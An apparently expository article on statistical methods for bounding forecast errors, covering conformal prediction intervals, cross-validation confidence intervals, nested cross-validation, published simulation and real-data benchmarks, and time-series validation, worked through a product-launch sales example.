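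They suggested that stability might rule out such failures, and *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that it does, including for the jackknife+. It is less clear what happens without a stability assumption. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) describes it as an open question whether Vovk's method is valid for a given training set when it uses typical measures of error. *PRESCCO* (2026), which studies prediction intervals for patients when one predictor is only partly observed, notes that the large-sample distribution of the jackknife+ interval length is unknown and that the length could vary widely between samples.

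### Coverage for each kind of launch

The manufacturer also wants 95% coverage for every combination of price and advertising budget. Bian and Barber cite proofs that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions when the predictors vary continuously. Almost no two launches have exactly the same price and budget, so the manufacturer can't tell from the data how widely sales vary at any one combination.

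Coverage for a few broad groups is achievable. If 50 of the 100 past launches were extensions of existing products and 50 were new kinds of product, the manufacturer could sort each group's errors separately and use the 49th smallest. Every group needs at least 19 errors for a 95% bound, so this soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows.

Another approach is to scale the errors. Along with each fold model, the forecaster fits a second model $\hat s^{(-j)}$ that predicts the typical size of the error, for example by regressing absolute errors on the predictors. Each held-out error is then divided by its predicted size, and the result is multiplied by the predicted size for the new launch:

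$$U_i = \hat f^{(-j(i))}(x_{\text{new}}) + \hat s^{(-j(i))}(x_{\text{new}})\,\frac{e_i}{\hat s^{(-j(i))}(x_i)}.$$

The bound is again the $r$-th smallest $U_i$. The worst-case guarantee still holds because the proof relies only on comparing pairs of numbers, so it also applies to scaled errors. The guarantee requires that the scale model, like the forecasting model, be fitted without the launches in fold $j$.

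In the earlier example, the error standard deviations are 4 units for extensions and 10 for new kinds of product. If the scale model predicts these correctly, both groups have 95% coverage. If it predicts 5 and 8 instead, the margins are 8.6 and 13.8 units, and coverage is 98.4% and 91.6%, compared with 99.9% and 89.5% for the pooled normal bound. Overall coverage is still 95%, and even this rough model brings both groups closer to 95% than the pooled bound does, but only an accurate model gives each group 95% coverage.

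*AK-MCS-C2* (2026) estimates the probability that an engineered system will fail, using a version of the jackknife+ for Gaussian processes. Because a Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty at each point, the intervals vary in width. They keep the usual coverage guarantee, but it still holds only on average over training sets.

### Distribution-free bounds on the average error

Concentration inequalities give upper bounds on a model's expected error without assuming normality or relying on a central limit theorem. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. If a fixed model's squared error always lies between 0 and $B$, and its average over $m$ independent test cases is $\bar L$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected squared error is at most

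$$\bar L + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The manufacturer's average squared error is 63.7 across five folds of 20 launches. Suppose it knows that no error can exceed 30 units, so $B$ is 900. Applying the inequality to each fold with $\delta = 0.01$ gives a 95% upper bound of about 369 on the average expected squared error of the five fold models, which corresponds to a typical error of 19.2 units. The bound from the usual standard error, which assumes normal errors and ignores dependence, would be 78.5, or 8.9 units.

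The bound is wide because it has to hold even for the worst distribution between 0 and 900. It also depends on a cap that the manufacturer may not know. If errors could reach 60 units, $B$ and the margin would be four times as large. Sharper inequalities exist, but they can also give far wider intervals than a central limit theorem, as in the regression experiment described earlier.

A bound on the average error is also a poor way to get a bound on sales. Suppose the manufacturer knew that its errors had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exactly 7.98 units, but didn't know the shape of their distribution. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable can exceed its mean by a given number of standard deviations, would put the 95% bound 4.36 standard deviations above the forecast, at 134.8 units. The correct bound is 113.1 if the errors are normal and 115.9 if they are exponential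 with a long upper tail. Sorting the errors gives a bound much closer to these because it uses the observed shape of the distribution instead of allowing for every possible shape.

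## Simulations where the true error is known

The guarantees for CV+ hold even for the worst possible data, and the central limit theorems apply only to large samples. Simulations show how the intervals perform on more ordinary data and smaller samples. Researchers choose a population, draw many datasets from it, compute an interval from each and count how often the interval contains its target. This is the main way to check intervals for a model's expected error, which the manufacturer can never observe, even after it learns how many units a launch sold. Researchers who know the population can calculate that error or measure it on a huge fresh sample.

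Poor coverage in a simulation proves that a method can fail. Good coverage is weaker evidence that the method works in general, because the result might depend on the chosen population, which usually has independent observations and never changes. Simulated time series relax these assumptions. The coverage estimate also varies by chance. If a method's true coverage is 95%, the estimate from 500 datasets will usually be between 93% and 97%, and the estimate from 2,000 datasets will usually be between 94% and 96%.

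### Where the usual interval for the expected error fails

Bates and colleagues began with the classification problem mentioned earlier, which has 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, only four of which matter. The best possible rule would misclassify 20% of cases. They fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a fixed penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and computed the usual interval from the average held-out error and its standard error. The intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

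Those two figures agree closely. If the estimate is normal and its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2.65} = 1.63$, an interval meant to extend 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate extends only 1.01 and misses 31% of the time. The intervals therefore missed too often because their standard errors left out the covariances between held-out errors, not because they were centred in the wrong place.

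The usual interval also performs poorly in problems less extreme than one with 1,000 features and 90 observations. In ordinary least squares with 20 normally distributed features, Bates and colleagues found poor coverage with fewer than about 400 observations. With ten observations per feature, as in the manufacturer's case of 100 launches and 10 predictors, the interval missed the true error about 50% more often than it should, so a nominal 90% interval covered it about 85% of the time. The number of folds made little difference, although more folds helped moderately in small samples.

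In this setting, the coverage does not depend on the true coefficients or the correlations between the normally distributed features, so one simulation covers all of these cases. The result still assumes a correct linear model with normal noise of constant variance.

More data does not help if the number of features grows with it. When Bates and colleagues increased both in proportion, coverage of the fitted model's error stayed well below the nominal level. They also shifted the intervals to remove all bias, which is possible only in a simulation, but the intervals still missed too often on both sides.

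### Nested cross-validation step by step

Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation as a remedy. It measures how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the truth by comparing it with errors on data that the estimate never used. With ten folds, the steps are:

1. Set one fold aside as the outer fold.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine folds and average the held-out errors. Call this the inner estimate, $\bar e_{\text{in}}$.
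3. Fit one model to all nine folds and calculate its average error on the outer fold, $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.
4. Record the squared gap, $a = (\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2$.
5. Record the sampling noise of the outer average, $b$, which is the variance of the individual errors in the outer fold divided by their number.
6. Repeat with each fold as the outer fold, then reshuffle the data and start again, about 200 times in all.
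7. Subtract the average $b$ from the average $a$.

The result estimates the mean squared error of the inner estimate. Write $\mathrm{Err}$ for the true expected error of the model fitted to the nine folds. The method relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{in}} - \mathrm{Err})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{out}} - \mathrm{Err})^2\big].$$

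The identity holds because the outer fold is fresh data for that model. The model's average error on the fold therefore differs from $\mathrm{Err}$ only by sampling noise, which is unrelated to the error in the inner estimate.

Subtracting $b$ removes the random variation in the outer average and leaves a confidence interval for the expected error. Bates and colleagues point out that a simpler approach, widening the inner interval until it contained the outer average often enough, would instead produce a prediction interval for the average error of a small batch.

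Suppose the manufacturer's 100 launches have squared errors with a standard deviation of 90. The mean over an outer fold of ten launches then has a sampling variance of $90^2/10 = 810$. If the held-out errors were independent, the inner estimate from the other 90 launches would add $90^2/90 = 90$, and the average squared gap between the two would be 900. If dependence doubled the variance of the inner estimate, the average would be 990. The method has to detect this 10% difference in an average of very noisy squared gaps, which helps explain why it needs so many splits.

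Three adjustments turn the result into an interval:

- The estimate describes cross-validation on 90 launches, so it is multiplied by 0.9 to approximate the figure for 100. In the example, the standard error becomes 9.0 units with independent errors and 12.7 with the doubled variance.
- The standard error may not be smaller than the usual one or more than $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, which rules out implausible values.
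- The inner models learn from only 80% of the data, so their average error is usually too high. The method estimates this bias by comparing the inner average with ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, and shifts the interval down.

Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not rule out nested cross-validation, because the method uses many runs on smaller training sets instead of one run on the full data. Its unadjusted estimate is unbiased for the mean squared error at that smaller size, but only approximately unbiased after rescaling to the full sample.

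### Misses on each side of the interval

A manufacturer that wants an upper bound on its model's error only cares about misses where the true error is above the interval. Bates and colleagues report these misses separately and label them "Lo", meaning that the interval is too low. (Their caption refers to the point estimate falling outside the interval, but they must mean the true error.) The intervals have a nominal level of 90%, so each end should fail 5% of the time, and the upper end is a 95% upper bound. The table gives the results when the target is the expected error of the fitted model.

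| Model and data | Upper end too low: usual | Upper end too low: nested | Lower end too high: usual | Lower end too high: nested | Width of nested relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100 observations, 20 features, best possible error rate 33% | 8% | 5% | 10% | 3% | 1.23 |
| The same, best possible error rate 23% | 3% | 1% | 11% | 4% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic, 90 observations, 1,000 features | 12% | 7% | 16% | 6% | 1.53 |
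| The same, 200 observations | 7% | 5% | 14% | 3% | 1.66 |
| The same, 90 observations, correlated features | 10% | 8% | 20% | 5% | 1.80 |
| Sparse linear, 50 observations, 500 features | 8% | 3% | 14% | 9% | 1.27 |
| The same, 100 observations | 14% | 2% | 13% | 3% | 1.89 |

The usual upper bound failed between 3% and 14% of the time, and in six of the seven settings it failed less often than the lower bound. This is because cross-validation tends to overestimate the error, which makes both bounds higher. In the second row, for example, the average estimate was 30.4% and the true error rate was 28.7%, and the upper bound was too low only 3% of the time. The upper bound alone is therefore usually more reliable than the two-sided figures suggest, but not always. In the last row, it failed almost three times as often as it should.

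Nested cross-validation reduced the upper bound's failure rate in every row, to between 1% and 8%. Bates and colleagues note that both methods performed poorly with 50 observations and 500 features, but the nested interval's excess misses there were all at the lower end. Its upper bound failed most often in the sparse logistic problems with 90 observations, at 7% or 8%. These figures have a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess failures. In the least-squares example with 20 features, nested cross-validation had good coverage at every sample size, though its intervals were somewhat too conservative in very small samples.

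Intervals from testing on a single held-out 20% of the data were more than twice as wide as the usual ones, yet in the two sparse linear problems the true error was still above their upper ends 14% and 11% of the time.

Nested cross-validation takes far more computing time than ordinary cross-validation. A model fitted without two of the folds can be used twice, with either fold as the outer one, so ten folds require 45 such models, plus ten that each leave out one fold. Over 200 splits, this takes 11,000 fits, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. Bates and colleagues put the ratio at about 1,000. Their examples used fast models and took between 6 and 46 seconds, but at a minute per fit the procedure would take more than a week. They expect the usual interval to do better when there are more observations per feature and when the model has a stronger penalty, but exactly when it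 fails is an open question.

### A benchmark of 13 methods

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compare 13 methods on 19 populations in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They propose no new method, so they have less reason to choose favourable examples. For each combination of population, sample size, model and error measure, they draw 500 datasets of up to 10,000 observations and compute nominal 95% intervals. They treat a fitted model's average error on 100,000 further cases as its true expected error.

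This design requires more than five million independent cases per population. They found only one suitable existing dataset, from a physics simulation, and simulated the other 18 datasets. For seven of these, they trained a language model on the rows of a real dataset and used it to generate new rows. Three more imitate the correlations in medical datasets, and the remaining eight come from standard simulators.

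They first discarded methods whose coverage averaged below 85% or whose intervals were typically more than about twice the ideal width. After further checks, five methods remained. The table shows how many model fits each needs in typical or recommended settings.

| Method | Model fits | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cross-validation interval | 5 or 10 | Narrow, with coverage generally good but too low; poor for decision trees |
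| Single split, 90% for training | 1 | Coverage about 91% on average, but much wider |
| Repeated random splits with Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 25 | Recommended above 100 observations |
| Comparison of two half-samples | 105 or 510 | Recommended at all sizes; slightly wide |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds | 625 | Recommended up to 100 observations |

In these simulations, the correction for overlapping samples does well with random splits, the setting it was designed for. With 25 splits and 10% of the data in each test set, it nearly doubles the standard error. Its good performance with random splits is not evidence that it suits k-fold cross-validation.

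Bates and colleagues expected Nadeau and Bengio's other proposal, the half-sample method, to give intervals that are much too wide. The method randomly splits the data in half many times and calculates the standard error from the average squared difference between the two halves' estimates. If the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, the intervals should be about 1.4 times too wide. But Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe the widths as only slightly conservative and the coverage in small samples as remarkably accurate. Their results are averages over many problems, so the extra width may offset other faults in harder problems.

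In the least-squares example of Bates and colleagues, Austern and Zhou's variance estimate gave intervals about twice as wide as nested cross-validation with 200 observations. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the published formula makes the standard error too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which would explain part of the difference. They tested the corrected version in their benchmark, but it was not among the final five methods. Neither was any method based on the bootstrap, which refits the model to samples drawn from the data with replacement.

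The usual interval's coverage sometimes worsened as samples grew. This happened with models that keep improving with more data, because the interval narrowed faster than the gap in error between the fold models and the refitted model closed. The effect was strongest for a method that trains on only half of the data. With random forests, which average many decision trees, that method's coverage was about 90% in small samples and fell drastically in larger ones. The benchmark reports only two-sided coverage, but this bias makes the estimated error too high, so the misses should be cases where the true error falls below the interval. An upper bound should therefore be safe, though higher than necessary.

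The main averages leave out three of the benchmark's nine populations with numerical outcomes, because every method did very poorly on them. These three have extreme outliers, heavy tails or highly correlated features. Coverage improved considerably with an error measure that limits the influence of extreme errors. For a manufacturer whose sales include occasional huge successes, these three populations may be more relevant than the 16 that were included, and the published averages would then be too optimistic.

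Good intervals were also harder to get for models with automatic tuning. With only three repetitions, nested cross-validation did notably worse for a tuned neural network, and the limits meant to rule out implausible values determined nearly all of its standard errors. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues conclude that every available method fails in some scenarios. They did not study dependent data.

### An estimate for one particular model

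The usual cross-validation estimate gives little information about whether the refitted model is better or worse than average. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, avoid this problem by evaluating a different model. They split the data once, fit a model to the training part and recommend using that model without refitting it. The test part, though it may be small, then provides direct evidence about that model.

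They improve this evidence with further random splits. The average error over all the splits shows how accurate such models usually are, and the differences between splits, after allowing for sampling noise, show how much the models vary. Let $\bar e_0$ be the recommended model's average error on its test set, with sampling variance $\sigma_0^2$. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average over all splits and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true expected error from one model to another. The simpler of their two estimates is

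$$\frac{\bar e_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat\mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the manufacturer trains on 80 launches and finds an average squared error of 50 on the other 20 launches, with a standard error of 20. The average error over all splits is 64. If the models' true errors have a standard deviation of 5, the combined estimate is 63, because the small test set is weak evidence that this model is unusually good. If the standard deviation is 20, the estimate is 57.

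Pan and colleagues compute intervals with a Bayesian version that also allows for uncertainty about the average and the variation between models. They simulated 150 observations with 50 features, four of which mattered, and used 39 further splits. Whatever the size of the test set, their point estimates were about as accurate as the better of the single-split estimate and the cross-validation average, or more accurate. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals was less consistent, ranging from 89% to 95% for a numerical outcome and from 85% to 93% for a yes-or-no outcome. They also checked the method on bicycle-rental records, using 300 observations for fitting and testing and about 17,000 to measure the true error. Coverage there was between 93% and 96%.

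The drawback is that the recommended model is never trained on the test data. In the launch example, holding back 20 of the 100 launches barely changes the typical error with 10 predictors, but makes it 16% larger with 50, which is a large increase to accept for a better estimate of the error.

### Intervals for the next outcome

Prediction intervals were much more reliable in simulations than confidence intervals for the expected error. Barber and colleagues draw 100 observations from a linear model with normal features and noise, fit it by least squares, and vary the number of features from 5 to 200. When there are more features than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and they use the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For each number of features they run 50 trials, with 100 new outcomes in each, and compare coverage with a target of 90%.

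With fewer features than observations, the ordinary leave-one-out interval around the refitted model covered about 90% of outcomes, and the jackknife+ interval was almost identical. This held with 50 features, where the manufacturer's confidence interval for the expected error would be in serious doubt. The two intervals differed when the number of features was close to the number of observations. With exactly 100 features, the ordinary interval covered only about 50% of outcomes, while the jackknife+ interval still covered about 90% and was only slightly wider.

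The ordinary interval failed there because least squares is extremely unstable when the number of features equals the number of observations. With slightly more features than observations, adding an observation brings the model closer to that point and increases its error. With 102 features and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 51 for a model fitted to 99 observations and 101 for a model fitted to 100. The leave-one-out errors are therefore too small for the refitted model, which makes the forecast. Earlier examples of models that get worse with more data were contrived, but a standard regression does the same in this range. With many more features than observations, the model becomes stable again and the two intervals agree.

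The other methods also behaved as the theory suggests:

- Intervals based on errors on the fitting data had zero width and zero coverage once there were at least as many features as observations, because the model fitted the data exactly.
- The minmax version of the jackknife+ covered more than 90% of outcomes throughout.
- Split conformal prediction kept its coverage at about 90%, but its intervals became very wide near 50 features, because its model learned from only 50 observations.

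CV+ needs far fewer fits than the jackknife+, but its intervals tend to be slightly wider because each model is trained on less data. Barber and colleagues report that its coverage is typically at or slightly above the nominal level, well above the theorem's worst case. In this simulation, neither method adds much coverage over the ordinary interval when there are fewer features than observations. When the two numbers are nearly equal, CV+ or the jackknife+ is the safer choice, although penalizing large coefficients would also make the model more stable and probably improve the forecast.

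## Tests on real data with observations held back

Real data may be less regular than simulated data, so researchers also build intervals from part of a real dataset and check them against the observations they held back. They can check a prediction interval directly, because it should contain the outcomes themselves. A confidence interval for the expected error can only be checked approximately, because researchers have to estimate the true expected error from the average error on the held-back observations, which has sampling noise.

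If an interval is built around the average of $n$ observations and checked against the average of $m$ others, and both averages are equally noisy per observation, the variance of the gap between them is about $1 + n/m$ times the variance of the first average alone. A correct 95% interval would appear to have 94% coverage with 100 observations for the interval and 1,900 for the check, but only 83% with an equal split.

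### Five fold scores on 1,800 datasets

The 55% coverage figure mentioned earlier comes from *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, in which Simon Roth took about 1,800 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, withheld half of each and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Each interval was the average of the five fold scores plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and Roth counted how often it contained the AUC on the withheld half.

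Coverage was between 54% and 57% for logistic regression, random forests and single decision trees. Replacing 1.96 with the Student's t multiplier for five scores, 2.78, raised coverage to about 70%. Roth then compared six methods on 1,761 datasets, this time running cross-validation three times on each.

| Nominal 95% interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Normal multiplier | 61.4% | 57.2% |
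| Student's t | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| The same correction with another multiplier | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Fold standard deviation, not divided by $\sqrt5$ | 87.4% | 86.5% |

The two identical rows probably come from the same calculation. Roth attributes the match to different multipliers that happen to cancel, but two different multipliers applied to the same standard error give intervals of different widths.

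Copies of the same row in the bootstrap samples are a likelier cause of the 22.4% than the instability of decision trees. Roth attributes it to instability, arguing that this makes the intervals too narrow. With five folds, about 55% of test rows have a copy in the training data, and a decision tree can memorize those copies, which shifts the whole interval too high. Roth's experiments with duplicated rows support this explanation, since single decision trees benefited most from the duplicates.

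Roth recommends the last method in the table, which has the best coverage. But leaving out the division by $\sqrt k$ widens the interval by a factor that depends only on the number of folds. The factor is 2.2 for five folds and 3.2 for ten, so the 87% coverage applies only to five folds. For the manufacturer's five fold scores, the method's one-sided 95% bound on the expected RMSE would be $7.88 + 1.645 \times 1.41 = 10.2$ units.

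### How much of the shortfall is dependence?

According to Roth, coverage is low because the fold models share training data, which makes the scores dependent and the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. But coverage would be well below 95% even if the scores were independent.

With five independent normal scores, the correct multiplier is 2.78, so 1.96 gives only 88% coverage. The withheld half has as many rows as the half used for cross-validation, so its AUC should be about as noisy as the cross-validation estimate. The added noise makes the typical gap $\sqrt2$ times as large and reduces coverage to 76%.

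The typical gap must be larger by a further factor of about 1.65 to get from 76% to the observed 55%. The table applies the same factor to the other methods.

| Assumptions | Multiplier 1.96 | Student's t | Fold standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal scores, exact target | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Equally noisy target | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Gap a further 1.65 times as large | 55% | 70% | 87% |
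| Observed | 55% | 70% | 87% |

The factor was chosen to match only the first column, but it also reproduces the other two. This suggests the calculation is roughly right, although the last observed figure comes from the comparison with three repetitions.

The remaining factor is close to Roth's 1.7, but dependence may not explain all of it. The model scored on the withheld half was presumably trained on more rows than the fold models, and its AUC can differ from the average over possible training sets. Fold scores can also be far from normally distributed on easy datasets, because AUC cannot exceed 1. The experiment does not separate these causes.

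Coverage was 56% or 57% in every size group, from datasets with fewer than 200 rows to those with at least 5,000. Roth concludes that the problem is a structural property of the variance estimate. However, every dataset had five scores and an equal split, so those two causes would reduce coverage equally at any size. Dependence usually matters less in large samples if the model is stable. It can persist, though, when a model is fitted by one measure and judged by another, as it was here.

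If the error measure is an average over observations, forecasters can calculate the standard error from the individual errors rather than from only five scores. In the real-data experiments of *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, intervals based on the large-sample theory for such averages outperformed the most popular alternatives.

### Crime rates and crops

Bates and colleagues measure the fitted model's error with much less noise. They repeatedly draw 50 or 100 observations from a larger dataset, use them to fit the model and compute intervals, and then test the model on the many observations left over. One dataset has crime rates and 99 demographic features for 1,994 US communities. The other has 174 radar and optical measurements of Canadian fields, which the model classifies as corn or oats. The models are linear and logistic regressions with a penalty that sets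 many coefficients to zero.

As in their simulations, each end of the interval should fail 5% of the time.

| Data and sample size | Upper end too low: usual | Upper end too low: nested | Upper end too low: single test set | Lower end too high: usual | Lower end too high: nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, 50 | 20% | 13% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Crime, 100 | 13% | 7% | 24% | 4% | 2% |
| Crops, 50 | 8% | 6% | 31% | 6% | 2% |
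| Crops, 100 | 6% | 5% | 15% | 6% | 4% |

In most of the simulations, the usual upper bound failed less often than the lower bound, but on the crime data it failed three to five times as often as the lower bound. The cross-validation estimates were not too low on average. With 50 communities, their mean was 0.031 and the true error was 0.029.

A likely reason is that squared errors are skewed. A small sample often contains none of the few communities with very large errors, and then both the average and its standard error are too low. Even if the errors were independent and normal, a nominal 95% upper bound on their mean square would be too low roughly 10% of the time with 50 observations. Crime rates probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Nested cross-validation helped, but with 50 communities its intervals were 2.8 times as wide as the usual ones, and their upper ends were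 still too low 13% of the time.

A single test set gives poor results on the crop data because a fifth of 50 observations is only ten test cases. With a true error rate of 10.6%, a model classifies all ten correctly about a third of the time, and the interval then lies close to zero. A manufacturer with 50 past launches should not judge the model's accuracy from only ten of them.

### Intervals for single outcomes

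Prediction intervals did much better on some of the same data. Barber and colleagues tested intervals with a target coverage of 90% on the crime dataset and two others. In one, the outcome was the number of comments each of 52,397 blog posts received in the next 24 hours. In the other, it was 33,005 people's use of medical services. Both of these outcomes were highly skewed, so they added one and took logs. They repeated the test 20 times on each dataset, each time drawing 200 observations for training and testing the intervals on the rest.

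The tests used ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, with no attempt to make them especially accurate. The blog data had more features (280) than training observations. Even so, the ordinary leave-one-out interval and the jackknife+ both had coverage extremely close to 90% and were similar in width. For the less stable models, the jackknife+ interval was sometimes slightly wider and had slightly higher coverage.

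The other methods mostly behaved as they had in simulations. Ten-fold CV+ was also well calibrated. Split conformal prediction had reasonable coverage, but its intervals were sometimes much wider than those of the jackknife+.

The two sets of results on the crime data fit the pattern in the simulations, where an interval for the next outcome could be accurate even when an interval for the average error was not. They aren't strictly comparable, though, because the models and sample sizes differ. The prediction intervals were also two-sided and used absolute errors, so their good overall coverage doesn't show that the upper ends alone were correct. Finally, random selection made the training and test observations exchangeable, but time-ordered observations may not be exchangeable.

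### What repeated splits add

A forecaster can split the same data many times and average the results. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measure how much precision this adds. Their "sample gain" is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise estimate. They mostly use random splits with 20% of the data for testing.

Suppose the evaluation errors from any two splits have correlation $\rho$. The gain from $K$ splits is then approximately

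$$G_K = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. If two models make the same errors on the same observations, $\rho$ is about 0.2, the share of one test set that also appears in another. The formula then gives a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200. In simulations with 1,000 training observations, ridge regression had gains of 4.1 and 4.8.

The limit of about five makes sense because the full dataset is five times the size of one test set. A single run of five-fold cross-validation tests every observation once, so it should get close to this limit without repetition if the model is stable.

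Gains can be larger if the fitted models vary, because different models make different errors on the same observation. After 200 splits, the gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly generated features. For models classifying real tissue images and customer reviews, it reached about 11 after only 20 splits. Eve and colleagues suggest running three to five splits, then deciding whether to continue based on how strongly the models' errors are correlated on observations held out in more than one split.

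Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true error before comparing splits, so the gain covers only noise from the limited test data, not differences in accuracy between the models. A gain of 10 therefore doesn't provide ten times as much evidence about the model the manufacturer will use.

Using more splits also doesn't give a valid standard error. With $\rho = 0.2$, treating the split scores as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 2.4 with 20 splits and 7.1 with 200.

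Repeated splits can still reveal occasional failures. On the review data, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat another, BERT, in most single splits, but it sometimes failed to learn, so its average accuracy was slightly lower. BERT came out ahead in 24% of runs with a single split and 56% with 20 splits.

### Choosing a model on the same folds

Forecasters often cross-validate several models and keep the one with the lowest error. That error is low partly by luck, so the chosen model's held-out errors tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. This happens even if no fold model trains on the observations it predicts, because those observations helped to choose the model.

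Suppose the manufacturer tries ten equally good models, each with normal errors and a true standard deviation of 7.98 units. With 100 independent errors, each pooled RMSE has a standard error of 0.56 units. If the ten RMSEs were independent, the lowest would average about 7.1 units. But the models predict the same launches, so their RMSEs are correlated and the lowest would average closer to 7.98.

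| How the model is chosen | Average RMSE | Coverage of a "95%" bound on sales | Coverage of a "95%" bound on the expected RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 7.98 | 95% | 93% |
| Best of ten, correlation of 0.8 | 7.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Best of ten, independent RMSEs | 7.1 | 93% | 48% |

Selection therefore has little effect on the sales bound here, but it can ruin the bound on expected error. It would affect the sales bound more with fewer launches or many more candidate models.

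Roth measured the effect of selection on 2,047 datasets. The best of ten model configurations, chosen by its test-set score, had an AUC 0.040 higher on average than a randomly chosen configuration scored by cross-validation. The difference was positive in 92% of datasets. Part of this difference is a real improvement, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. With 100,000 rows, where luck should hardly matter, the difference was still 0.035.

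Roth estimated the share due to luck by comparing this difference with the gain from choosing the best of ten random seeds for the same algorithm. The estimate was about 90% at typical dataset sizes, but it is doubtful. The gain from choosing seeds was about 0.06 at both 500 and 2,000 rows, then fell to 0.007 at 5,000. Sampling noise should fall by a factor of only about 1.6 between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, and the set of datasets also changed between those sizes.

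The comparison also shows a difference when there is only one configuration, and so nothing to choose. That difference should average zero, but it was −0.021, which is far too large to be chance across so many datasets. In a related experiment on choosing between algorithms, the difference was 0.013 whether there were one, five or eleven candidates. Roth calls this selection bias, but there is no selection with one candidate. There is good reason to expect a selection bias, but these experiments do not measure its size reliably.

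### An outer loop of untouched folds

The remedy is to treat the choice of model as part of the fitting procedure and test the whole procedure on data that played no part in the choice. Roth credits Varma and Simon with showing in 2006 that unbiased estimation after model selection requires this kind of nested cross-validation. It has the same two-level structure as the method for confidence intervals described earlier, but a different purpose:

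1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Cross-validate every candidate on the remaining data and choose the best.
3. Fit the chosen model to all the remaining data, predict the outer fold and record the errors.
4. Repeat for every outer fold. The winner may differ from fold to fold.
5. Run the same selection on the full dataset and use the winner for the actual forecast.

The manufacturer should base its bound on the errors from step 3, not on the winning scores from step 2 or step 5. With ten candidates, five outer folds and five inner folds, the procedure takes 306 fits, while ordinary cross-validation takes 51, including the final refit.

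Every decision based on the data has to be made inside the cross-validation loop, including which predictors to use, how strong a penalty to apply and when to stop training a neural network. Eve and colleagues count tuning as part of the learning procedure if it uses only training data. The CV+ guarantee also covers a procedure that selects its own model, as long as each selection is made without the fold to be predicted and does not depend on the order of the observations.

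## Forecasts of later periods

The tests on real data used randomly chosen held-back observations, so training and test cases came from the same period. A real forecast is for a period after all the data. Because outcomes close together in time are often similar, random folds let a model learn from the months on either side of the one it predicts. They also don't reproduce the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the real forecast is made.

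### Random folds on time-ordered data

Suppose the manufacturer forecasts the monthly sales of one product. Each month's deviation from the long-run average is $\phi = 0.9$ times the previous month's deviation, plus fresh normal noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 8$ units. With 100 months in ten random folds, the months just before and just after a held-out month are both in the training set about 83% of the time. A flexible model that follows the series through time can then fill the gap between two known values. At best, its error has variance

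$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\phi^2}.$$

A forecast $h$ months ahead has only the past to go on, and even with $\phi$ known exactly its error variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

The table shows what happens if the manufacturer uses the gap-filling errors to set a 95% upper bound on a real forecast.

| Task | Typical error | Coverage of the "95%" bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a one-month gap | 5.9 | 95% |
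| Forecast 1 month ahead | 8.0 | 89% |
| Forecast 6 months ahead | 15.5 | 74% |
| Forecast 12 months ahead | 17.6 | 71% |

Most of the loss in coverage comes from forecasting further ahead. Coverage falls by six percentage points for forecasts of the following month and by another 18 points for forecasts a year ahead.

The effect on real data can be much smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, the source of the 55% coverage figure for fold-score intervals, also compares random folds with time-ordered ones on 129 datasets that have a time column. On the 14 with genuine timestamps, random folds raised the AUC by an average of 0.023. The difference was close to zero on datasets without real drift. However, 14 datasets is a small sample, and a small change in average AUC is weak evidence of how often a bound on a single outcome would fail.

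### When ordinary k-fold still works

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation, with random folds, can be used for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a series only from its own past values.

To apply it, the forecaster turns the series into rows, each with one outcome and the few values before it, and shuffles the rows. If those past values capture all the dependence, the rest of each outcome is new noise, which the noise in neighbouring rows doesn't help to predict. In the example above, a model that predicts each month from the previous one would have held-out errors of about 8 units, which is the right size for a forecast one month ahead.

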